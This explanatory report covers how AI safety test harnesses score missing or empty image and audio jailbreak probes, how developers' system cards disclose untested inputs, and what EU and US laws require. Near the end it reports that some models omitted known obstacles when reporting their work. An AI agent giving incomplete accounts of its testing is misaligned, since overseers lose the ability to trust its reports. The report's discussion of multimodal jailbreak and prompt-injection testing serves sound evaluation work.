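The table gives an invented example with 1,000 planned attempts.

| Group | Planned attempts | Share (w_g) | Success rate (p_g) | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 800 | 0.80 | 2% | 16 |
| Image | 150 | 0.15 | 40% | 60 |
| Audio | 50 | 0.05 | 25% | 12.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 1.00 | 8.85% | 88.5 |

If only the text probes run, the harness divides 16 by 800 and reports 2%. When all the probes run, it reports 8.85%, more than four times as high. The rate for the worst category rises even more, from 2% to 40%.

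The tester can't calculate the full figure without the missing results, but can put limits on it. Let m be the share of planned attempts that never ran, and r the success rate among those that did. At best none of the missing attacks would have worked, and at worst all of them would have:

(1 − m) × r ≤ full rate ≤ (1 − m) × r + m

In the example, m is 0.2 and r is 2%, so the full rate is between 1.6% and 21.6%. The gap between the limits always equals m. Running ten times as many text prompts would make r more precise, but the missing 20% of the plan would still leave a gap of 20 percentage points.

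A harness that counts skipped attempts as passes reports the lower limit, 1.6%. Counting them as passes is worse than leaving them out, because every probe that fails to load then improves the score.

The limits are wide, but a team with a release threshold can still use them. Suppose it won't release a product with a rate above 5%. The text successes already contribute 1.6 points, so the total would pass 5% if more than 17% of the attacks in the missing fifth worked. Published rates for image and audio attacks range from almost nothing to 89%, so the team can't rule that out. For its own small sample, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, recommends direct measurement and explicit missing-data scenarios like this one over estimated values.

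The 8.85% also depends on how the plan weights the three groups. With equal weights, the same success rates would give 22.3%. In the customer-service team's scan of 4,000 text attempts, adding 50 pictures with a 40% success rate would raise the overall rate only from 2% to about 2.5%. A single pooled figure can therefore hide a serious weakness even when every probe runs, unless the report also gives a rate for each modality.

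### Why the missing results are not a random sample

Losing 200 attempts doesn't necessarily distort the score. If an unreliable network had dropped every fifth attempt in the example, regardless of type, the scan would have kept 640 text, 120 image and 40 audio attempts, and the expected rate would still be 8.85%.

A missing package or a text-only connection removes whole types of attempt, mostly those using images and audio, where safety training on text may not carry over. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* found such a gap when testing four kinds of image attack on six leading models. So developers have often defended least against the inputs that are hardest to test.

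The reported rate is off by m × (q − r), where q is the rate the missing attacks would have had. In the example, q is 36.25%, which accounts for the 6.85-point difference. The bias can also go the other way. GPT-5.2 resisted pictures better than text in Ma and colleagues' tests, so a text-only scan of a model like that could overstate the full rate.

Survey researchers often correct for missing answers by giving more weight to similar people who did respond. This correction would work for a scan that lost half its audio recordings, but a scan that lost all of them has no audio results to reweight.

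Uneven gaps also distort comparisons between products. Suppose attacks succeed 3% of the time against a rival assistant in a text-only scan, and 8.85% of the time against the assistant in the example in a full scan. The rival looks safer, although it did worse on the text attacks, the only ones both assistants faced. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents behave when evidence is missing, had similarly uneven coverage. In one setting, its records of critical omissions ranged from 1,020 to 3,060. It assigns no outcome to untested conditions and matches conditions before comparing settings.

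### What zero successes can prove

If a report shows no successful attacks, the true success rate p may still be above zero. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result. After 800 failed text attacks, a tester can be about 95% confident that the success rate for text attacks is below 0.4%.

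The calculation assumes that every attempt comes from the same source. The 0.4% limit was calculated from text prompts, so it applies to text prompts and not to photographs. For an image attack that nobody tried, n is zero, so the calculation sets no limit.

Even for text, n may be smaller than it looks. Garak collects five replies to each prompt by default, according to NVIDIA, so 800 replies may come from only 160 prompts. If the model treats a prompt the same way every time, the limit is closer to 3/160, or 1.9%. *Paper2Skill* (2026), which turns published jailbreak research into reusable tests, does not count dialogue turns, judges' votes or repeated requests as independent cases.

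A persistent attacker may also succeed more often than the single-attempt rate suggests. At 2% per attempt, an attacker with five independent tries would succeed 9.6% of the time. But tries are rarely independent, and *EvalSafetyGap* warns against extrapolating without stating how they depend on one another. Garak directly measures success over repeated tries with hit@k, the share of prompts for which at least one of k replies is harmful. In garak's example, 20% of the replies to five prompts are harmful, but every prompt gets a harmful reply within five tries.

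Garak also gives a 95% confidence interval when it has at least 30 results. For 16 successes in 800 attempts, the interval is roughly 1% to 3%. It accounts for random variation among the attacks that ran and, where garak has the data, known detector errors. It doesn't account for missing probes, so the true 8.85% lies far outside it. The interval can be even more misleading when no attacks succeed. Garak uses the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing results, so if those contain no successes, a plain bootstrap gives an interval of 0% to 0%.

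### What an empty reply means

A probe can also run and get no response. The model may have refused by returning an empty output, a filter may have blocked the answer, or the connection may have failed.

Dreadnode's *Multimodal Red Teaming* tells users to treat an empty spoken reply to a clearly harmful clip as a refusal, "not an error". It adds that a harmless clip returns full audio and a transcript, so users could send one as a check. If the harmless clip gets an answer and the harmful one doesn't, the empty reply is more likely to be a refusal.

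The check can't rule out every fault. In *Empty output*, the security company Mindgard treats an empty response as a possible problem in generating or transmitting the reply, which may lead to misclassification. Mindgard suggests looking for token limits, which cap the amount of text a model handles, because some of its attacks are very long. A short harmless clip could get through a limit that blocks a long attack.

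According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's help site, one Azure error means the company's content filter blocked or truncated a response. A blocked response is a real defence if the product's customers get the same filter, but it reveals little about the product if the filter exists only on the tester's account. A truncated response might still contain harmful instructions.

If a tester sends 50 recordings and gets 10 harmful answers, 20 refusals and 20 empty replies, the success rate depends on how the harness scores the empty replies.

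| Reading of the 20 empty replies | Calculation | Audio success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10 ÷ 50 | 20% |
| Unscoreable, so left out | 10 ÷ 30 | 33% |
| Successful attacks, because there was no refusal | 30 ÷ 50 | 60% |

garak's audio probe appears to count an empty response as a successful attack, while its FigStep image probes probably count one as a pass. According to garak, the audio probe's detector, MitigationBypass, looks for typical refusal phrases and records a successful attack if it finds none, and an empty string contains none. The FigStep detector instead looks for text that the picture should have induced, according to garak, which an empty string also lacks.

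That applies only if the connection returns an empty string. If it returns Python's `None` instead, garak treats the reply as unscoreable and leaves it out. So a small detail in the connection's code can change the audio rate in the example from 60% to 33%.

Inspect's *Scoring Policy* separates these cases by whose output failed. An empty reply from the tested model scores zero by default and stays in the total. If the grading model's verdict is unreadable, Inspect leaves the attempt out of the total and counts it as unscored. If scoring crashes, Inspect records an error and by default stops the run.

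These rules make sense for an exam, where a blank answer earns no marks. In a safety test, the meaning of a zero depends on what the test's author chose to score as one. A missing answer counts as safe if a one means that the attack worked, but as a failure if a one means that the model refused properly.

Inspect's summary can also omit missing verdicts. When Inspect runs a test twice and gets one correct answer and one unscored result, it averages them to a perfect score and reports no unscored samples. The unscored result remains in the detailed log.

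*Paper2Skill* doesn't count a transmission error alone as a definite failed attack, and it reports a rate with a denominator of zero as "not applicable" instead of zero. But it notes that its `guard_success_rate` data fields have used different denominators in different places. Two figures with that label may not be comparable.

### Replies in sound and pictures

garak scores only text, so it can score a spoken or pictured reply only by the words that come with it. Each message has one field for text and another for an attached file, and the text field can be empty (garak, *attempt*). The change *update detectors to reflect immutable attempt prompt* (jmartin-tech, 2025) makes detectors return no result when a message has no text. As a result, the total excludes any spoken reply without a transcript, even a harmful one.

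If the connection supplies a transcript, garak can score the words, but a caption may not reveal what an image shows. Suppose a model returns a dangerous diagram with the text "Here is your picture", and the detectors check only that text. MitigationBypass would find no refusal and record a successful attack, as it would if the diagram were harmless. FigStep's detector would find none of the expected text and record a pass.

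Dreadnode also scores only text by default. Testers can add separate scorers for images or audio, and the result for each attempt is then the highest score in any modality. With an audio scorer, a harmful spoken answer still counts even if the target also types a refusal. Leaving out a scorer can make the target look safer but never more dangerous, because it can only lower the highest score or leave it unchanged.

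These calculations also assume that the detectors are right about the replies they do score. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) compared garak's usual detectors with a language model that judged the same replies. Over about 23,000 replies from three models, the detectors and the judge disagreed more than 5% of the time in 22 of 25 attack categories, and more than half the time in six. Reported scores varied by up to 33% in either direction depending on the detector. The limits of 1.6% and 21.6% in the worked example would be too narrow if the text detector were unreliable.

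### garak's overall grades

Garak also converts results into grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Each pairing of a probe and a detector gets one grade for its pass rate and another for its Z-score, which compares the target with other models. A Z-score of +1 means the target's pass rate was one standard deviation above the other models' average.

garak combines grades by taking the lowest, so that good results can't hide an important failure. This works well for probes that ran, but a probe that never ran has no grade, and its absence can only raise the combined grade or leave it unchanged.

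For example, testers can group garak's results by the OWASP list, a widely used catalogue of security risks. The list's prompt-injection category includes both the FigStep probes and text probes. If the text probes all get a 4 and a FigStep probe gets a 1, the category gets a 1. If FigStep doesn't run, the category gets a 4, and the report still shows the prompt-injection heading.

Some teams want one number for the whole scan. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes how to produce it. Garak first takes the lower of the two grades for each pairing. It then sorts the pairings by tier of importance and leaves out everything below tier 2. Next it calculates the harmonic mean for each of the two remaining tiers, which is the number of grades divided by the sum of their reciprocals. This average gives low grades extra influence. Finally, tier 1 counts twice as much as tier 2:

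total = (2 × tier 1 mean + tier 2 mean) ÷ 3

Garak's published formula for the total score has no term for a probe that did not run. Its averages use only grades that exist, and the total comes from a summary of the finished report, according to the original proposal by garak developer leondz. Garak rounds the total to one decimal place.

Suppose every tier 1 pairing in a scan gets a 4, and so do nine text pairings in tier 2. Without FigStep, the total is 4.0. If a FigStep probe runs and gets a 1, a complete failure on pictures, the tier 2 mean falls to 3.1 and the total to 3.7. With 49 text pairings in tier 2 instead of nine, the same failure would lower the total only to 3.9.

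AudioAchillesHeel can't change the total because it is in tier 9, garak's tier for duplicated, deprecated, fluctuating or non-adversarial probes. The total would be the same whether the target resisted every recording, complied with every one or never received any.

A FigStep result might not count either if garak has no comparison data for it. According to the garak proposal, probes missing from the comparison set might be left out of the total, and how to treat missing Z-scores was an open question. The developers choose comparison models by size, age, provider and openness, according to garak's *Calibration*, which doesn't list the ability to read images as a criterion.

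Garak's developers rejected a percentage score because 100% would suggest that a target was fully secure, which garak can never show. In their guide, they call relying on the total instead of the full report "a security risk - without exceptions". The full report shows weak results that the total hides, but it has no row for a probe that never ran.

Garak prints a checksum, a short code computed from the run, with each total. If two scans have different checksums, their totals are not comparable, but the guide does not say that matching checksums make them comparable. The proposal called for a key based on details such as the version and configuration. If the checksum covers only those details, a laptop without the image files and a fully equipped server could produce the same checksum after running different sets of probes.

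## Do published safety reports say what was not tested?

People outside a company rarely see the output of its test harness. Instead, they see the system card, a safety report that the developer publishes with a model and that summarises the results it chose to include. OpenAI's recent cards list some tests that the company retired or never ran, with reasons, but are less clear about attacks through pictures and sound.

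If a card doesn't mention a test, the developer may still have run it and kept the result private or published it in another card. For example, OpenAI's red teamers attacked its newest voice models with altered audio, but the company published no scores for those attacks and mentioned them in only one phrase. Without that phrase, a reader could not have known about the attacks.

### Two OpenAI cards compared

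GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accepts text and images and replies in text, according to the computer-vision company Roboflow. GPT-Live-1 and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, from July 2026, hold spoken conversations. The table compares two 2026 OpenAI documents, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* and the *GPT-Live System Card*, and gives section and page numbers.

| Question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Live-1 and mini |
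|---|---|---|
| Does the non-text input have its own safety results? | Yes, for images (4.2, p. 12) | Yes, for speech (3.1, pp. 2–4) |
| How many tests were there? | OpenAI does not say in its description of the image tests | OpenAI does not say |
| Did testers try jailbreaks through that input? | OpenAI does not say in its jailbreak section (5.1, pp. 13–14) | Yes, with altered audio, but there are no scores (4, p. 4) |
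| Are there results for tool use? | Yes (4.1.3, p. 12; 5.2, p. 15) | No; OpenAI notes that the models have little tool access of their own (5, p. 5) |
| Does OpenAI name tests it left out? | Yes, two retired prompt-injection tests, with the reason (5.2, p. 15) | Yes, tests of AI self-improvement, with the reason (5, p. 5) |
| Does OpenAI report a faulty run? | Yes, a misconfigured health test (change log) | OpenAI does not say |

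OpenAI describes Astra's image tests in three sentences and a table. The tests combine text and images in requests the model should refuse, and measure how often its reply is safe. Astra mostly did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hate, but OpenAI says that difference is not statistically significant. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, so a reader can't judge how large a decline would have to be for the test to detect it.

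The text jailbreak tests are more elaborate. In one, models trained to attack other models wrote a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half came from an attacker OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so those prompts test whether the defences work against unfamiliar attacks. In the other, different attackers adapted to Astra's answers over several turns, and Astra passed only if it resisted every attempt. OpenAI doesn't mention pictures when describing either test.

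The image tests come from ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025. OpenAI does not say whether any of the tests disguise the request, as FigStep-Pro does. Unless some do, a good score in section 4.2 is weak evidence about how the model handles disguised requests in images.

OpenAI reports more about its tests of tool use. In the agentic tests, it judged the model's actions as well as its final reply. It also tested instructions hidden in outside content, and the share of attacks that Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the instructions in its internal tests were hidden in screenshots. Gray Swan, the company behind the public competition on hidden instructions, ran further tests.

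OpenAI also limits what readers should conclude from the jailbreak results. It attacked the model without the classifiers that protect it in the finished product, so the scores cover only one layer of defence. Developers building on Astra can't use these scores to judge how well those classifiers handle a photograph.

### Omissions that OpenAI states openly

The Astra card omits results from two earlier prompt injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling". OpenAI explains that recent models have saturated them, meaning that they score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. This is proper notice by Evron's rules, because OpenAI names the missing tests in the document that readers use.

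The reason is open to dispute, though. A saturated test can still show that a new model has become worse, even if it can't show which of two strong models is better. Models can get worse between releases. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card for Astra's successor, quotes OpenAI as having observed "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and responded by changing what both new models refuse. OpenAI may still run the retired tests privately, and its newer injection tests may catch the same faults. Because the company named the tests it retired, outsiders can at least ask about this.

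The GPT-Live card contains the clearest statement of a skipped test. OpenAI explains in 22 words that it did not run its tests of AI self-improvement, which measure how well a model could help build better AI, because GPT-Live-1 and its smaller version are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

GPT-Live-1 hands difficult work to OpenAI's stronger models, but OpenAI reviewed the voice model's risks "when operating without delegation". Its judgement that the voice model is too weak to need the tests therefore applies to that model alone. For the cybersecurity and biological risks of delegated work, OpenAI relies on the safeguards of the models that do the work.

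Neither card has a comparable sentence about image or audio jailbreaks. Such a sentence would be easy to write, for example "We ran no jailbreak tests with disguised images" or "We ran these tests but are not publishing the results".

### Speech tests since GPT-4o

GPT-4o was one of the first widely used models to take in and produce speech directly. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) describes putting extra effort into audio because audio brought new risks, such as identifying a speaker or generating someone's voice without permission. OpenAI also tested text and vision.

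For many of the audio tests, OpenAI took existing text tests and had software read them aloud. This let the company reuse large sets of prompts and compare answers to the same request in writing and in speech. It also described the method's weaknesses. Code and equations are awkward to read aloud. A synthetic voice may not represent real users, who speak with different intonation, over background noise or at the same time as someone else. A test that examines only the words of a reply can miss a sound effect or a change of voice.

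Later experiments by Kumar and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues confirmed the concern about noise and overlapping voices, so reading a text test aloud is a fairly weak audio attack. But OpenAI had stated the method and its limits, so readers in 2024 could already see which attacks the scores might not cover.

The GPT-Live card reports two sets of tests. One uses recordings of voice conversations that people had agreed to share, which addresses part of the earlier concern about synthetic voices. For the other, OpenAI generated difficult requests from its safety policies and converted them to speech. The table shows the score for Advanced Voice Mode (AVM), the predecessor, before the arrow and the score for GPT-Live-1 after it. Higher scores are safer, and the maximum is 1.00.

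| Category | Real users' prompts | Synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.76 → 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.90 → 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Hate | no result | 0.87 → 1.00 |
| Gore | no result | 0.61 → 0.97 |

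If OpenAI had published only the synthetic results, the new model would have seemed much safer on mental health and emotional reliance. On real users' prompts, the mental health score did not change and the emotional reliance score fell. OpenAI warns that good synthetic results may not carry over to real use and that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous. Both comparisons somewhat favour the new model, because OpenAI built the tests around the older models' weak points.

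The card reports no results from real users for hate or gore, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. There may have been too few suitable recordings, since the company describes synthetic prompts as a way to cover rare situations. Or OpenAI may have run the tests and left out the results. The card doesn't include enough information to tell which explanation is right.

OpenAI doesn't state the number of prompts either, but its claims about significance allow a rough estimate. It describes the fall from 0.88 to 0.82 on emotional reliance as not statistically significant. Under a standard test at the 5% level, with n separate prompts for each model, a fall of that size becomes significant at about

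n = (1.96 ÷ 0.06)² × (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.18) ≈ 270

The published scores are rounded, so the true fall could be as small as 0.05, which would raise the limit to about 390 prompts. If OpenAI used a test like this, the category therefore probably contained a few hundred prompts at most. It could have contained more if the significance test was stricter.

It is also unclear whether the first set tested audio input. OpenAI writes that it transcribed the real recordings, generated the model's response and evaluated it. The model may have received the audio, with the transcript used only for judging the response. If the model received the transcript instead, the test would cover what people say to a voice assistant but not how the model handles their voices. For the synthetic set, OpenAI says explicitly that the speech was the input.

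OpenAI also does not specify whether its judges listened to the replies or read them, so the third weakness it identified in 2024, that text can miss something in the sound, may still apply.

The red teaming covered more unusual attacks, including childlike voices, impersonation and altered audio. Testers attacked the model before its safety training, to get a baseline, and then in two more rounds. They worked without the product's outer safeguards. OpenAI concludes that its fixes are "robust" but does not publish success rates or name the languages the testers used.

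The card also gives no score for one of the main defences in the finished product, a system that checks the conversation as it unfolds and can interrupt the model, play a spoken safety message or end the call. SALMONN-Guard provided this sort of audio-aware protection in Yang and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI may have measured how well its own version works without publishing the result.

### One product, several cards

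A person using ChatGPT may talk to GPT-Live-1, have another model do the harder work and then ask for a picture. OpenAI reports on these models separately. The lack of speech results in the Astra card is therefore not a gap, because GPT-Live handles speech.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a card for image generation, with results for two new generators, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, and an older one. For requests about wrongdoing, the card gives three percentages for each system. These are precise enough to suggest that the test used 245 prompts, a number that fits all nine percentages. At that size, one prompt changes a score by about 0.4 percentage points, which helps readers judge whether a small difference matters.

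Separate cards make it harder to see attacks that cross from one model to another. Suppose a customer plays a recording that persuades a voice model to pass a harmful task to a stronger model with tools. The GPT-Live results cover what the voice models say when working with delegation, but not whether a spoken attack can make the second model take a harmful action. Good speech results and good tool results would not rule out such an attack, because it may depend on how the voice model rewords the request.

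Cards also rely on older cards to describe their tests. OpenAI's Astra card refers readers to ChatGPT Agent for the origin of the image tests and to the GPT-5.6 card for the prompt-injection tests. A reader may have to trace a test back through several releases to find out how many kinds of attack it contains.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable, which anyone can use, has additional safeguards against dangerous tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Only Fable's scores therefore include the effect of these safeguards. Readers need to know which configuration each image test used, especially if the extra safeguards handle text better than images.

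The next version, Claude Fable 5.2, accepts text and images and produces text, according to TrustList's product listing, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises better vision. This makes fresh image tests more important, because poor vision may have protected earlier versions. The card's contents list, as given in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), includes a section on safeguards and harmlessness (4) and another on agentic safety (5), which covers prompt injection (5.2). A buyer can tell from these titles where to look for tool-use results, but not whether the attacks arrived as text or as images.

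OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a more specific heading for speech. By Mowshowitz's numbering, section 2.2.4 covers safeguards for real-time models, and sections 2.2.3 and 2.2.6 cover jailbreaks. A reader who checked only one of the jailbreak sections could easily conclude that a result reported in the other was missing.

### Corrections after publication

OpenAI changed the Astra card several times in its first month. On September 22, 19 days after publication, it revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The change log does not include details of the error. The correction shows that a faulty run can finish, produce a plausible score and appear in a leading developer's card. The same could happen with a picture test that ran without its pictures.

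In a change dated September 9, OpenAI also cautioned that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". Later that month it added appendices for two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and for a new line of always-on agents. The card had none of this on the first day, so anyone who reports that a card omits something should give the date of the version they read.

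Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a change log too. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected figures in three places that had named Mythos instead of Fable. It also corrected Fable 5's best-performing setting on Vending-Bench from "max effort" to "high effort". These errors are small, but a similar one in a safety result could attribute one configuration's score to the other.

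Developers can correct a wrong number because someone can see it and question it. People are less likely to notice a test that never produced a number, so change logs reveal faulty results more reliably than missing ones.

AI agents could make the problem worse if developers use them to run tests and write up the results. According to Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's findings, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Such an agent might report on a night of testing without mentioning that the audio files had failed to load. There is no evidence that this has happened while preparing a system card, but a developer could guard against it by comparing the agent's account with the harness's logs.

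### When the card arrives late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, in April. During those weeks, people could send the model text, pictures and sound, but had no card showing which of these Google had tested.

The delay meant that early users could not take the results into account, but it does not show that Google skipped any tests before the release. A late card is also easier to notice than an omission from one published on time. To notice that a card leaves out audio jailbreaks, a reader has to know that the model accepts audio and that such attacks exist.

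### What outside evaluators disclose

Outside evaluators can also leave out whole modalities, but some make the limits easy to find. Ma and colleagues state at the start of their report that they tested seven models in three modes: language alone, vision with language, and image generation. They didn't test audio, although one of the models, Gemini 3 Pro, accepts it. Readers can quickly find this gap by comparing the three modes with the model's inputs. Ma and colleagues also explain why they omitted adaptive image attacks.

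Their use of one protocol for all the models also helps readers, because a modality that is missing for one chat model is missing for all of them. When each developer chooses its own tests, two cards can both contain an "image safety" score and have little else in common. Ma and colleagues similarly complain that fragmented evaluations obscure how safe a model is in realistic use.

Dziemian and colleagues' account of a competition is a better example of disclosure for individual models, because the researchers stated which models were not tested on the screenshot scenarios and why. This is close to NIST's "notapplicable" status, with the reason attached.

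### Why a developer might leave a test out of its card

Safety reports leave out what was not tested partly to save space. The Astra card runs to more than 70 pages, according to its contents list, and a full record of every probe would make it much longer. Even Mowshowitz, who reads these cards closely, skips the parts that look as he would expect. But a short table of inputs and kinds of attack would take less than a page. In the GPT-Live card, which is only five pages long, OpenAI explained one test it had not run.

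Security is a better reason for withholding details. Published attack prompts could help people misuse a model, and developers might train later models on them, which would make the test useless. A list of untested inputs could also point attackers to a weak spot, but anyone with a camera can try a picture attack in seconds, so hiding the gap protects little. For the most sensitive tests, a developer could write "run, results withheld" so that buyers know the test took place without seeing a prompt or a score.

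Developers may also have fewer tests to report. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations and found few for anything other than text. Researchers have since published many image and audio attacks, so the shortage is a weaker explanation in 2026 than it was in 2024.

Some private results may be too rough to publish as figures. A red teamer who spends an afternoon distorting recordings can find a serious fault without measuring a meaningful success rate, because the attempts are few and each depends on the last. Publishing "0 of 12" could make the model look safer than the evidence supports. The developer can instead describe the work in words, as OpenAI did for GPT-Live, and add how many people took part, how long they spent and which alterations they tried.

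## Do laws and reporting standards require untested inputs to be listed?

None of the main laws on advanced AI expressly requires developers to list the tests they did not run. The European Union's code of practice comes closest, because a developer that discovers a serious gap after release may have to correct its report to the regulator. California, New York and Illinois mostly hold developers to their own published promises, so whether a developer there must disclose that it never tested speech depends largely on whether it promised to disclose such gaps.

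Suppose a large developer releases a model that accepts speech. A missing software package stopped all its audio probes, and its system card gives good text results without mentioning audio. Would the developer have to disclose the gap? (The customer-service team would have no duties under any of these rules, because it built its assistant on another company's model.)

### The EU Code of Practice

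Companies can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that signatories who follow the Code comply with the Act.

Measure 3.2 requires evaluations "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk". The Code names four such risks: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and mass manipulation. Kumar and colleagues used altered recordings to get answers about CBRN weapons, so a developer would struggle to argue that speech is irrelevant to that risk. The developer in the example has therefore probably broken the Code by not testing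 speech.

Before release, the developer must give the EU's AI Office a model report with "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". An evaluation that never ran has no results, and nothing else on the Code's list of required contents obliges the developer to disclose that it didn't run. The Code does require explanations for some other omissions. A company that used no outside evaluator must justify that, and one that lacks some facts about a serious incident must record this in its incident report.

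The AI Office also gets at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These could expose a picture test that ran without its pictures, but not a test that never ran, because it would have no samples. If the pictures were missing from half the items in a large test, five samples would include a faulty one about 97% of the time. If they were missing from one item in ten, the chance would be about 41%.

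The strongest duty arises after release. Under the Code, developers must update the model report if they have reason to believe that their case for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined", for example because the assessment was materially inaccurate. The update must include a log of what changed and why. If a developer found the failed audio probes in its logs a month after release and realised that they could change its conclusions, it would have to tell the AI Office, though the duty might never arise if the developer never checked its logs.

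The public is entitled to much less, because developers have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive material. The Code may also not cover ordinary harmful content. Developers must consider risks such as violent or hateful material and child sexual abuse images, but they have to evaluate these risks only if they conclude they are systemic.

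### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a transparency report with each new model, and this report can be part of a system card. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the report must list "the modalities of output supported by the frontier model". The law doesn't require a list of inputs. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could satisfy this item by writing "text", without mentioning images.

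Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. The requirement covers assessments they "conducted", so the developer in the example could summarise only its text tests.

The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer's framework promised to test every input for help with biological weapons, missing audio tests would breach it. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that claimed to have tested speech, unaware that the probes had failed, might rely on that exemption, but its belief might not count as reasonable if nobody had checked the logs. The law's wording does not settle whether a report that gives only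 text results can be misleading because of what it omits.

SB 53 is stricter about results a developer redacts than about results it never obtained. A developer that redacts part of a published report must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. These requirements don't cover a test that never ran, because it produced no results to redact.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It requires a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. A model that gives self-harm advice in response to a photograph would normally fall outside this definition, as would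 an assistant tricked into paying a few refunds. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls the bill "very light-touch".

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by New York and California as identical, and they nearly are. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lists only outputs and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. But it requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework, words that California's law does not include. A detailed framework gives regulators more promises to check. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for breaking the framework.

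New York lawmakers considered requiring outside audits but dropped the requirement from the final version of the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois kept the audit requirement in its AI safety law, SB 315. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the governor signed the bill on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law.

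Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor's report must describe the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed, and must describe and explain any "material deviations" from the law's requirements. The developer then publishes the report with redactions.

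An auditor could well find the missing audio tests by comparing the framework with the test logs. If the framework promised tests of every input, the auditor would have to report the missing tests as a deviation, assuming it was material. If the framework promised only "appropriate evaluations", the auditor might have nothing to report, which gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

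The Illinois law uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and also lists only outputs. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, was broader. As introduced, it would have required large chatbot providers to publish child-protection plans.

| Rule | Risks covered | Must the developer disclose that its audio probes never ran? |
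|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Four named systemic risks, plus others the developer identifies | Not expressly, but it must correct a report whose conclusions the gap undermines |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | No, but it can't claim to have run them or break a promise to run them |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Same as California, and from 2028 an auditor must report material breaches |

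### Voluntary guidance

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is more direct. Under Measure 1.1, organisations should ensure that risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured are properly documented". NIST's Generative AI Profile (2024) applies the framework to generative models. But organisations can document a gap without publishing it. The instruction also covers risks rather than inputs, so a developer that had tested for biological risk only in text could consider that risk measured.

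This guidance could still become legally binding. All three state laws require large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks. A developer that promised to follow Measure 1.1 would then have to do so.

The most detailed standard for reporting evaluations is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts and presented in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). It has 28 criteria for reporting tests of what a model knows about chemical and biological weapons. Readers can give a report one point, half a point or zero on each criterion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three developers' reports from spring 2025.

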